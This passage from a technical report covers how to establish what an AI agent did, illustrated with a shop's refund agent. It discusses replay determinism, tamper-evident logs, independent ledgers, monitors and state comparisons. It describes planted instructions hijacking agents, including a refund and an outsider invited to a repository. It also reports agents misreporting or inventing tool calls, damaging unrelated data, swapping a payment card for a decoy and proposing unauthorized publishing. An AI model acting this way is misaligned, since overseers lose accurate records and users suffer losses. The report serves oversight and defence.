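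Rounding also matters when the temperature is above zero. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that rounding shifts a token's probability noticeably when that probability is between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when it is close to 0 or 1. So even with the right seed, a repeat is most likely to differ from the original run where no single token was close to certain, and those are often the points an investigator cares about.

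### A changed environment

The refund agent also reads results from other systems. If the shop reruns it with live tools, the order database will show that the customer already has a refund. The agent may then decline to issue another, or it may pay out a second 80 euros. In other cases, someone may have edited a web page an agent relied on, or another agent may answer the same question differently. The provider may also have updated the model. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later as "a new experiment".

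The effects of small changes in the environment can be mistaken for rounding differences. One model that Cooper and colleagues tested uses a template that adds the current date to its instructions. When a set of tests ran past midnight, the change of date caused up to 37.6% of prompts to give different results on different chips.

*Replayable Financial Agents* distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenter freezes the environment. Stored tool responses are not enough for a controlled replay, because the agent may make a call it did not make the first time. The experimenter must decide in advance how to handle such calls and reset any simulated accounts between attempts.

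Some systems also replay the model's responses. In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), the software looks up each call to the model by a fingerprint of its full contents and returns the stored response. The replay is exact because the software doesn't call the model again. A developer could use it to check whether the harness dropped the amount from a refund request, but it provides no new evidence about the model's reasons because it doesn't repeat the model's computation.

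### Making the arithmetic repeat

The easiest remedy is to record the conditions of the original run. Cankaya lists these as the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Most of these stay fixed while a server is running, and the batch size adds one number per step to the record. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. In tests on parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, its results matched every value from four types of Nvidia chip. These conditions cover only the arithmetic, so repeating a run at a temperature above zero also requires the seed and sampling settings.

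A provider can instead make the output independent of the batch size by using batch-invariant kernels, routines that always add a request's numbers in the same order. With these kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. A test on a smaller model took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. Gond and colleagues found that the deterministic mode of SGLang, a popular serving program, processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second.

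Newer ways of making runs repeatable slow the model down less. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast routines and fixes only the settings that would otherwise depend on the batch. Its system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two serving programs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a leading open-weight model, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and use with "minimal performance overhead". Speed is therefore becoming a weaker reason for not making runs repeatable. Detent's guarantee applies only to a fixed deployment and fixed settings, so an investigator needs a record of both.

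LLM-42, the system built by Gond and colleagues, leaves the fast routines alone and corrects their results:

1. The server generates a group of tokens in the ordinary way, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It recomputes those tokens in a batch of fixed size, where the order of additions is always the same.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, adds the recomputed token at that point and discards the rest.
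4. It continues from there, and the customer receives only tokens that have passed the check.

Only requests that need an exact repeat go through the check. In a test with 11 simultaneous requests, one of which needed it, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 for ordinary serving and 415 for SGLang's deterministic mode. Even when every request needed the check, the server had to recompute at most 11% of its tokens. A shop could reserve the check for when its agent is about to move money, but it would have to request it before the run.

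Other systems control the shape of the batch so they can keep most of the ordinary routines. *CoRun* (2026) does this with scheduling and padding. *BlockLock* (2026) always generates text in a batch of 256 slots, which wastes computation when few customers are waiting.

None of this makes different types of chip produce the same results. Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32 bits, which makes rounding errors too small to matter in most cases. It cut the share of diverging problems to below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than a full 32-bit model. ReproFuse, by Cooper and colleagues, goes further by fixing the order of additions in the model's linear layers, which account for most of its arithmetic. The outputs of those layers were identical on all three types of chip, and the whole system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast. To keep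 these outputs identical, ReproFuse does not use the chips' tensor cores, the specialized units that do most of the fast arithmetic in ordinary serving.

ReproFuse does not cover attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model produced the same text for every problem on all three chips. In the last combination, the text for one problem differed because the attention calculation broke a tie differently on one chip, but the final answer was the same.

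### Checking a run that will not repeat exactly

A checker may not have the same chips or software as the provider, or may not know the batch size. DiFR is a statistical test for such cases. The checker feeds the recorded input and output through its own copy of the model, so a rounding difference at one token cannot send the rest of the text down another path. At each position, the checker adds the same seeded random numbers to its scores and finds the token *t̂* that it would have picked. It then compares that token with the recorded token *t**:

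δ = (ℓ[*t̂*] + *T* · *g*[*t̂*]) − (ℓ[*t**] + *T* · *g*[*t**]).

The difference δ is zero if the tokens match and small if rounding has reversed a near-tie. A large value is hard to explain by rounding. The checker averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs known to be honest.

In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the test could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 4 bits. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the honest runs came from several types of chip. For one mixture-of-experts model, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect that the temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0.

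An average is good at revealing faults that affect a whole service. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that lowered the quality of its models' answers for weeks before anyone noticed. But an average could hide one altered token, such as a changed amount in an otherwise genuine refund request. An investigator who suspected such a change would have to check δ for that token.

A second version of DiFR compares compressed copies of the model's activations, called fingerprints, and can detect 4-bit compression of the model from two tokens. It requires the provider to save the fingerprints during the run, and it does not check how the provider chose the words. A dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the real model and save fingerprints that match. Karvonen and colleagues therefore call them proof of "reconstructability" rather than proof that the model generated the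 text.

Both versions require the model's weights, so the shop could not use them on a commercial model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes an audit that keeps the weights secret. The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint that ties it to one model, and commits to the scores behind each answer when it gives that answer. An auditor then picks requests at random, and the provider has to produce evidence that it computed the answers correctly.

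### What a successful replay proves

If the provider repeats the refund run and gets the same trace and request, token for token, this shows that the stated model can produce that output from the stated input. A long match is also good evidence that nobody substituted a cheaper model or edited the output afterwards. A statistical match is weaker evidence, but it still makes it plausible that the output came unedited from the stated model.

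A replay is less informative about the input, because the complaint and the hidden line can lead to the same request. If someone deleted the hidden line from the stored email before the replay, the agent might still ask for 80 euros, and the replay would appear to confirm a false record. A copy of the email from the shop's mail server would be better evidence of what the agent read.

Anyone with the model's weights can use a perfect replay of the right input to test changes to the activations, but the replay alone does not explain why the agent acted. If the refund disappeared in a single replay without the hidden line, that would not show that the line had caused it. Removing any text changes the model's scores, and even a harmless edit can change the outcome when two options score almost equally. Measuring how much the line mattered takes many runs with it and many without it, as in the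 cue tests on reasoning traces.

A replay is not evidence of the effect either. If the payment service's stored reply was a timeout, the replay returns that timeout whether or not the customer received the money.

A failed replay proves even less by itself, since a different batch size can cause one. It is suspicious only if the checker has reproduced the original conditions or the differences are too large to come from rounding.

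### What many runs can show

Repeated runs can show how often an agent does something under given conditions. Suppose the refund agent obeys the hidden line in 30% of runs. There is a 70% chance that it won't obey the line in a single rerun, and about a 17% chance that it won't in any of five reruns. So one run in which the agent doesn't obey the line is weak evidence that it can resist the attack.

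Coding agents often behave differently when they repeat the same task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on 500 programming tasks, or 60,000 runs in all. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once for 52.9% of tasks and all five times for 15.5%.

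The spread on a single task can be much wider. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026), a study of a company's document-search agent, found that runs diverged mostly at the steps where the agent planned what to look up. An operator who wants a more consistent agent could start with those steps.

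For rare failures, the useful result is often an upper limit. If a bad outcome has probability *p* in each run, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 300 runs, this equals 5% when *p* is about 1%:

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If the true rate of bad outcomes were 1% or more, 300 runs would contain at least one at least about 95% of the time. A tester who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. After *n* runs with no bad outcomes, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs. One bad outcome in 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

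Cankaya uses the same arithmetic to plan audits of computing records. If 0.1% of a provider's records are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records the provider has.

A limit of 1% may not reassure a shop whose agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month, since close to 100 bad refunds a month would still be within it. The limit also applies only to the model, instructions, tools and mix of emails in the test. An attacker will look for wording the test did not include. If the provider updates the model, the shop has to start counting again.

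The 300 runs must also be independent. If the software is fully deterministic, 300 replays with the same seed and email produce one observation copied 300 times. The tester should keep the seed fixed when checking one disputed run, and change it for every run when estimating a rate.

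## What does a record of requests establish, and who must write it?

A request is much easier to preserve than the computation behind it, because it is a short piece of structured text that passes from the harness to another system, and any system along the way can keep a copy. An investigator who cannot find out why the shop's agent issued a refund may still establish exactly what it asked for, depending on how much detail the copy contains and who wrote it.

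### What the record should contain

The sample records in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describe an email request with seven fields, which would also suit a refund:

| Field | Example | What an investigator could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Refund agent 2.4.1 | Which version made the request |
| Account it acted for | The shop's support desk | On whose behalf it acted |
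| Tool | Create refund | What kind of action it requested |
| Exact arguments | Order 81, 80 euros | How much it asked to refund, and on which order |
| Grant and issuer | Grant 5531, from the authorization server | Which permission it relied on |
| Time | 4 March, 10:02:14 | Whether the grant was still valid |
| Correlation identifier | tx-19 | Which reply or payment belongs to this request |

The correlation identifier is a label that every system handling the request copies into its own log. If an order has two refunds of 80 euros, the labels can show whether the agent asked twice or the harness resent one request after a timeout.

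A good record also keeps both the action that the model proposed and the command that ran, because the harness can add or change arguments after the model has finished. *Agent Flight Recorder* stores the two separately. Its structured fields also made logs easier to search. In tests on synthetic data, a query for decisions by a safety rule returned only relevant events, while 1.3% of the results from a plain text search were relevant.

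Experts disagree about whether the reasoning trace belongs in the same log. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves it out because traces differ between models and versions, they raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected. The request record can serve its purpose without a trace, but an operator who keeps no traces loses evidence that may be impossible to recreate. Storing the trace separately, with tighter access, would meet most of the objections.

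### When the arguments are missing

Many logs leave out the most useful part of a tool call, its arguments and results, by default. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for monitoring software. In a version from spring 2026, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommended recording a tool's name and the call's identifier, but made the arguments and results "Opt-In". The document warns that arguments may contain sensitive information, and cites storage costs and privacy rules as reasons not to record the content of prompts and replies by default.

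A refund log with these defaults would show that the agent called the refund tool at 10:02, but not whether it asked for 80 euros, asked for 200 or left the amount out. The AIMS draft's minimum fields also leave out the arguments, although an early version of that draft, the Internet Engineering Task Force's *AI-Auth* (2026), requires operators to keep enough evidence to reconstruct an agent's behavior.

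An operator can protect sensitive arguments without discarding them. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the full content of each event, stores it separately and puts only a fingerprint of it in the log. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives the keys to those three and can check that the decrypted text matches the fingerprints.

A short value is easy to guess from its plain fingerprint. There are only 20,000 possible refunds between one cent and 200 euros, so a computer could fingerprint them all in moments and find the match. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a protocol for messages between agents, addresses this by mixing a random 32-byte value into each fingerprint.

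### One request written in several ways

Two accurate logs of the same request can have different fingerprints if, for example, one system writes the order number before the amount and the other writes it after. Recorders avoid this by first converting every request to a canonical form, with a fixed order of fields and only one way to write each number.

A canonical form cannot help when two programs read the same text differently. In Ghosh's example, some software reads the network address 0127.0.0.1 as 87.0.0.1, and other software reads it as 127.0.0.1. A gateway could record the text correctly and approve the request under one reading, and the request could then go to the other address. Ghosh's protocol treats a claim as unproven if its text falls outside a strict form that every checker must read the same way. In a test, two independently written checkers agreed on all 926 messages.

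Sometimes an auditor must know the receiving service's rules to tell that two requests are equivalent. At Stripe, for example, a refund request with no amount for a 200-euro order has the same result as a request for 200 euros. An auditor who compared only the text would find a mismatch, even though the effect is the same.

Labels that the agent chooses can mislead too. In another of Ghosh's examples, an agent names one of its calls "refund-81-approved". A person then approves the call, which may only have read a file. The approval is genuine, but it is not evidence that anyone approved a refund. To show that someone did, the record must link the approval to the tool and arguments that the person saw.

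### What a sealed log proves

Operators often offer a "tamper-proof" log as proof of what an agent did. Most such logs use a hash chain, which computes each fingerprint as

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁),

where *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, ‖ joins the two, and *H* turns the result into a new fingerprint of fixed length. Changing one entry therefore changes every later fingerprint.

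*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format with hash chains and optional digital signatures. *Agent Flight Recorder* goes further by publishing fingerprints on a public blockchain, where the operator cannot replace them. It combines the fingerprints of 100 events into one, and an auditor needs only seven other fingerprints to check any event against the published value. In tests, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history, with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds per event, and publishing the fingerprints cost $2.30 per 100,000 events.

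None of this makes an entry true. Suppose the agent asks for 200 euros and a faulty harness logs 80. The harness computes the fingerprint from the false entry, so the chain verifies. For the same reason, the hash chain in the *Hearsay* experiment, by Dai and colleagues, verified on 28 false records. A signature would show only that someone with the harness's key signed the entry.

A seal still has some value because it limits when someone can falsify a record. Once another party holds the fingerprint, the operator cannot rewrite the entry undetected after a customer complains. The refund would stay hidden only if the harness logged it falsely at the time, before anyone knew there would be a dispute. This protects well against a cover-up, but not against a harness that makes the same mistake on every run or that an attacker already controls.

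Signed receipts are similarly a good check on a model's account of its tool calls, but not on the software that writes the receipts. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that the software running an agent's tools sign one receipt per call, covering the tool's name, the time, and fingerprints of the input and output. If the model then reports five search results and the receipt records three, the software can detect the mismatch. It can also detect calls that the model invented or failed to mention.

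### How well can a reader judge the harness's record?

In most deployments, only the harness, the software that runs the agent, writes the record of requests. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept a log to which the harness could only add entries, and one of these logs had a checksum that the harness itself computed. The other thirteen kept no such log. A language model made these judgments, quoting the relevant lines of code, and a model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks.

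In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) found the same imbalance in 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described traces of agents' actions, but only four clearly described a validator independent of the agent. Some developers may have independent checks that they do not publish. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the US standards agency's cybersecurity center has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with.

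Dai and colleagues then tested whether careful readers could make up for the lack of a second record. They ran five coding harnesses on fourteen tasks, eight based on real production incidents and six from a standard programming benchmark. Three AI models and a panel of people read the records. The readers had to name the fault the agent had worked on, quote their evidence and judge whether anyone had altered the record.

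To answer the last question, the researchers copied 115 records and made one careful change to each copy. They removed a passage, rewrote one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one) or added something that had never happened.

| Reader | Named the fault | Called altered copies altered | Called clean originals altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
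| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The records were clearly useful, since the models named the fault in at most 17% of runs when they had only the final code. But they were poor at detecting altered records. Gemini caught the most, but it also raised many false alarms. If one record in ten were altered, only about 18% of the records Gemini flagged would be altered, compared with about 52% of those Claude flagged.

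Claude and DeepSeek had particular trouble noticing omissions, even when asked directly whether a record was faithful. Claude called seven of 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but it said the same of five of 13 faithful records. DeepSeek doubted eight of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Both models were better at spotting an invented sentence when asked to look for problems. When asked only what had happened, Claude quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

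The models also overestimated how well their evidence was supported. The researchers counted a quotation as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own words, even a tool result the harness had filed. By this lenient standard, 69%, 41% and 48% of the three models' quotations were corroborated, but the models' own estimates were 18, 55 and 46 percentage points higher. An AI auditor's statement that a log confirms its conclusion is therefore weak evidence in itself, because the auditor may be relying on the agent's account without noticing.

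### Records that were missing calls

In the study, SWE-agent, a popular research harness for coding agents, left requests out of its records even without any interference. It accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It also omitted some calls whose arguments it rejected. In 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked calls that the model had made.

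The remaining entries were accurate and in order, so the records looked complete. If the shop's harness did the same, its log could show a single refund request for 80 euros and omit an earlier reply in which the model had tried to refund three orders. The refused calls would not have moved any money, but a developer deciding whether to trust the agent would want to know about them.

Among 365 records that they had not altered, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. They could identify these 33 only because they had kept a second account of each run.

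### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues kept their second account, which they call a ledger, by recording activity at two points that a harness cannot avoid. A separate process logged every message between the harness and the model, and it also logged every program the harness started and every file that changed. The harness could not write to the ledger, and in the strictest test its only network connection was through the logging process.

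A program then compared the two accounts. Anything found only in the ledger was an omission from the record, and anything found only in the record was an invention or a rewrite. The program needed a short set of rules for each harness's format, with exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message.

| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records flagged in error |
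|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses, runs with DeepSeek V4 | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the original exemptions, 1 of 115 with later ones |
| Three harnesses, runs with GPT-5.5 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two harnesses, tested later with GPT-5.5 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The first row shows how much the false alarms depend on the exemptions, some of which the researchers wrote after reading the records. The second row is the best estimate of what an auditor could expect, because the researchers fixed every rule before the runs began. The program also reported omissions in 15 of those 84 clean records, but these were not false alarms, because SWE-agent had dropped calls.

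Giving the AI readers the ledger barely helped them name the fault. The benefit came from the mechanical comparison, which did not require anyone to judge which account sounded more plausible.

The researchers also tried to defeat the program, using a model that had been given its rules. None of the 65 attempts with newly written text got past the program, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record did. A one-line repair, which let each genuine sentence count only once, stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but the repaired program also flagged two of 21 clean records from one harness.

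A harness can also corrupt half of the ledger by giving the model false information. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the false result appeared in the ledger's copy of the conversation. The other half of the ledger contained the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. For the refund agent, the equivalent record would be a log at the payment service or at a gateway in front of it, since a copy of the model's messages alone would not be enough.

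The method assumes that whoever keeps the ledger is honest, because an operator who controlled both accounts could make them agree. The model provider's copy of the conversation offers a check, and for the GPT-5.5 runs the provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly. The shop and its model provider have different interests in a dispute, so agreement between their records is stronger evidence than agreement between two of the shop's own logs. The study covered only coding tasks that took at most seven minutes, and its ledger took up between one and three times as much space as the records it checked.

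### Passing records between agents

Who wrote a record also matters when one agent acts on another's word. Suppose the shop's agent asks a payments agent to issue the refund and adds that a person approved it. A signature on the message would prove that the shop's agent sent it, but not that its claim of approval is true.

In Ghosh's protocol, a message carries entries from a log that the sending agent cannot write, and the receiver labels each claim proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the sender's own report is never labeled proven. In Ghosh's test of 712 false messages, the protocol rejected 626, accepted 76 with a warning that a claim was unproven, and accepted 10 outright. An ordinary agent protocol without these checks accepted all 712.

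All ten errors involved accurate but outdated records. A set of software tests had passed, then failed after someone changed the code, and the sender cited the earlier pass. An independent record can therefore establish that a claim was true when it was recorded, but not that it is still true. The results also depend on an honest signing service, since the protocol has no defense against an attacker who controls the service that writes the log.

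### Setting the agent's reasons beside its actions

An agent's stated reasons become more useful when someone else has recorded its actions. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes an Agent Execution Record, in which the agent notes at each step what it intended, what it observed and what it concluded. Three separate tools capture what it did:

- A wrapper around each tool server logs every request and reply.
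- A trap in the command shell logs each command before it runs.
- A watcher logs each file that the agent creates, changes or deletes.

The agent can read these logs but cannot change them. After the run, a program compares them with the agent's notes and calculates a fidelity score between 0 and 1. The score reflects how many actions the agent reported, how many it hid or invented, and whether the tool names and arguments match. In the paper's example, an agent reports searching the Montreal region, but its request named Ashburn.

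An agent that reported 99 of 100 calls correctly would get a high overall score even if the one it got wrong was the refund, so an investigator should look at the individual mismatches. The shell trap also has gaps, since it would log that the agent ran a Python script but not what the script did on the network. The operator installs all three tools, so their logs are independent of the agent but not of the operator.

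Comparing the log with a stated reason can sometimes show that the reason is false. If the refund agent notes that "the photo shows a broken lamp", but a complete log shows that it never opened the photo, the stated reason is false. If the log shows that it did open it, the reason is possible but not confirmed, because the agent might have opened the photo and then followed a planted instruction.

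The paper's design is sensible, but nobody has measured its accuracy yet. The paper reports no full results. It describes plans to measure how often agents' notes match the captured actions and to have experts rate whether the stated intentions are correct on 50 sampled steps.

### What a sequence reveals

A series of requests can reveal problems that no single request does. One refund of 80 euros may be ordinary, but twenty to the same customer in an hour are suspicious. The sequence of requests matters too. An agent that looks up the customer's order and opens the photo before issuing a refund has at least gathered the relevant facts, unlike one that pays right after reading the email.

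*HARDE* (2026), which tests safeguards for agents, includes a case in which a user asked an agent to upload new files to a code repository. While reading the files, the agent came across a planted instruction and then tried to invite an outsider to collaborate on the repository. A fixed rule might have allowed the invitation, since such requests are normal. A monitor that read the whole run found that the invitation was unrelated to the user's task, traced it to the file, and blocked it. The agent then finished the upload. This is a single case, chosen as an illustration. The monitor also had the user's instructions and the contents of the files, which gave it more information than a list of requests alone would have.

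*AgentCanary* (2026) similarly puts the user's messages and the agent's calls, results and replies in one timeline with file changes and network activity. Other monitors look for known attack patterns. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes one that compares a series of tool calls with six typical stages of an attack and estimates which stage the agent has reached.

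A monitor can use the sequence only if the log preserves the individual steps. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) took cases that AI monitors had judged correctly and hid some of the detail without changing what the agent had done. When they merged several calls into one or hid the work of a second agent, about 31% of the correct verdicts became wrong or disappeared. When they shortened the earlier history, about 20% did. Restoring the missing detail recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. A harness that logs "handled the customer's complaint" instead of the five calls the agent made would cause the same kind of loss.

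When several agents share a task, someone also has to join their logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns this to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* helps join the logs by storing, with each delegated action, a link to the matching entry in the requesting agent's log.

### Why the purpose stays open

A sequence of requests can make one explanation more likely without proving it. Suppose the refund agent opens the photo before 90% of refunds prompted by valid complaints, but before only 30% of those prompted by planted instructions. The agent is seven times as likely to skip the photo when a planted instruction prompts the refund (70% against 10%). If planted instructions cause 2% of all refunds and valid complaints cause the rest, a refund made without opening the photo has a 12.5% probability of being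 caused by a planted instruction. That justifies a closer look, but a valid complaint is still the more likely cause.

An attacker can also weaken this evidence by writing the planted line so that it tells the agent to look up the order and open the photo first, which would produce the same requests as an honest refund. A monitor that also reads the agent's reasoning has more evidence, and AISI describes reviewing both actions and reasoning text as typical.

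Even without an attacker, agents can make identical requests for different reasons. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* describes two investigations of a failed database connection. Both agents check the program that accepts connections, one because it is testing each part of the system in order and the other because it recognized a code in the error message. Their requests up to that point are the same. If the program were working, a later step might distinguish the agents, since the first would go on to test the next part. If the program is broken, both have found the fault and may continue in the same way.

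## How can the effects of a request be established?

A perfect record of the refund agent's requests can show that it asked for 80 euros, but not that the customer received the money. When the shop reports that "the refund went through", it may be combining four facts, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Fact | Evidence for the refund | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone authorized the request | A grant from the authorization server | Whether the agent sent the request |
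| The agent sent it | The gateway's log | Whether the payment service acted on it |
| It took effect | The payment company's ledger, the customer's bank statement | Whether this was the right refund |
| The effect was what the user wanted | The price of the lamp, proof that it broke, the shop owner's own word | Why the agent issued the refund |

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, uses the term "anchor" for the source on which a verdict is based. An intent anchor shows that a person or platform approved an action, an effect anchor shows that the action happened, and a truth anchor shows that an answer matches a known fact. Confusing them leads people to read "authorized" as "executed" or "correct". Yin also requires an anchor's errors to be unrelated to those of the system under test. The payment company's ledger meets this condition, but a second language model's opinion that the refund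 went through does not, because two language models tend to make similar mistakes.

Yin's scheme has no separate anchor for sending a request. *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects* (Schrock, 2026), a draft internet standard, treats sending as a separate stage. Under the draft, once a system has sent a request, it must class the outcome as executed, failed or indeterminate. A timeout or an error message is not enough to class it as failed.

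The hardest fact to establish is what the user wanted, because a truth anchor needs a known right answer. Researchers who test agents can write down the correct final state in advance. The shop can likewise write down the correct price of a lamp, but not whether its owner would have preferred to send a replacement.

### Comparing the state before and after

The most direct way to find an effect is to copy the relevant data before and after the agent runs and compare the copies. The result depends heavily on which data the comparison includes.

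*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) compared complete copies of a simulated company's databases across 2,128 runs. In one task, the agent had to wait for a committee's approval before going ahead with a technical change. Three of the models caused damage in 20 runs of this task, and the benchmark's checker scored 18 of those runs as successes. The checker tested only whether the agent had reopened an incident and whether the change was still at the right stage, but in those 18 runs the agents had altered other fields, such as the description or the closing notes.

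A complete comparison still needs a list of permitted changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines collateral damage as changes that an agent makes during ordinary work without the user's authorization. To measure it, a tester must specify which objects and fields the agent may edit and whether it may notify anyone. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) handles this by comparing the final data with a reference state for each of 507 business tasks. This comparison also exposes duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects.

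Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, measured how much this kind of evidence adds to the agent's own record. One language-model judge read the record of what the agent did and said. Another judge, using the same model, could inspect the files and other data the agent left behind but could not see the record. Both reached a verdict on 127 confirmed harms:

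| | Caught from the state | Missed from the state |
|---|---|---|
| Caught from the record | 66 | 10 |
| Missed from the record | 33 | 18 |

Checking only the record exposed 60% of the harms, checking only the state exposed 78%, and checking both exposed 86%. In one case visible only in the state, an agent had replaced the user's payment card with a decoy, and the replacement appeared in its record as an ordinary write. Most of the harms visible only in the record came from agents that had followed a harmful instruction but left the data unchanged.

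The extra coverage came with more false alarms. On 86 harmless runs, the judge reading the record raised six false alarms and the judge inspecting the state raised 14. If a harm verdict from either judge were enough to flag a run, between 16% and 23% of harmless runs would be flagged. A single judge given both kinds of evidence inspected the state less thoroughly and missed more harms than the judge that had only the state.

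Some of the harms that both judges missed show the limits of looking at the final state. One had not yet taken effect when the judge looked. Another was a deletion, and without a copy from before the run, the judge could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. Comparing copies from before and after the run still misses anything outside the copied data, such as an email the agent sent, and anything the agent changed and then changed back. If the shop's agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, the final balance is correct even though the customer was overcharged until the refund.

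Checking too soon can also make a recoverable loss look permanent. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran small models on nine database systems and counted only the losses that remained after they tried each system's own recovery tools. No protected data stayed lost in 432 trials on Cassandra, which by default takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table. The rate of lasting loss was 15% on MySQL and SQLite, though the MySQL figure depends partly on a test setup that made one of its recovery logs unusable. A comparison made immediately after each mistake would have counted the Cassandra losses too.

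Finally, a difference between two copies does not show who made the change. The agent is usually the only one acting in a test environment, but in a live shop an employee may have issued the refund while the agent was running.

### Receipts from the system that changed

A receipt is a record of an effect from the system where it occurred. It can identify the request that caused the effect, which a comparison of two states can't do.

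*From Evidence to Effect* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests what receipts add when the contents of files cannot answer a question. One case concerns a rule for removing secrets from logs. Version 1 removes passwords but leaves browser cookies, and version 2 removes both. The project's history lists version 1, but a later run produced version 2 and submitted it to an outside publishing service. The service accepted version 2 in one variant of the case and rejected it in the other. An agent must make the working file match whichever version is now official. The files are the same in both variants, so only the service's response shows which version that is.

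The experiment had 32 such cases, combining four tasks, two models, two directions of change and the two publishing outcomes. The researchers ran every case under four evidence conditions:

| Evidence given to the model | Cases resolved correctly |
|---|---|
| Project history, with the newer file unavailable | 0 of 32 |
| Both versions of the file, with their context | 0 of 32 |
| The same, plus raw receipts | 32 of 32 |
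| The same facts as the raw receipts, in a structured format | 32 of 32 |

The important comparison is between the second and third rows, because the missing file made success impossible in the first row. The models never published the wrong version under any condition, even where the table shows zero. In the log example, both models declined to decide when they lacked receipts, which was right because the evidence fitted both outcomes. The researchers built the cases so that only the receipts could settle them, so the experiment shows that file contents can be insufficient, but not how often this happens in practice.

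The researchers also prove a general version of this result, which is close to the lemma about two histories in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. They add the converse, that evidence is sufficient to answer a question whenever the answer is the same in every situation that would produce that evidence.

A model may have enough evidence and still use it poorly. A separate test measured whether agents would propose publishing without permission. DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in all eight unauthorized cases when given raw receipts. With structured receipts it did so in none, mostly because it stopped giving a usable answer. GPT-5.4 Nano proposed publishing in one of the eight cases with raw receipts and in six with structured ones.

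A receipt covers only the effect it describes, at the time the system issued it. The payment company's receipt for a refund would not show that the harness had also sent the customer a confusing email. It would also be out of date if the customer's bank later returned the money. And if the payment company's software is faulty, the receipt may be wrong.

### Reconciling two ledgers

A shop can compare its ledger of refunds with the payment company's, much as an auditor compares an agent's log with a gateway's. If the payment company lists an extra refund, it may be a duplicate, the result of a request that the harness didn't log, or a refund that an employee issued by hand. The correlation identifier usually shows which of these it is.

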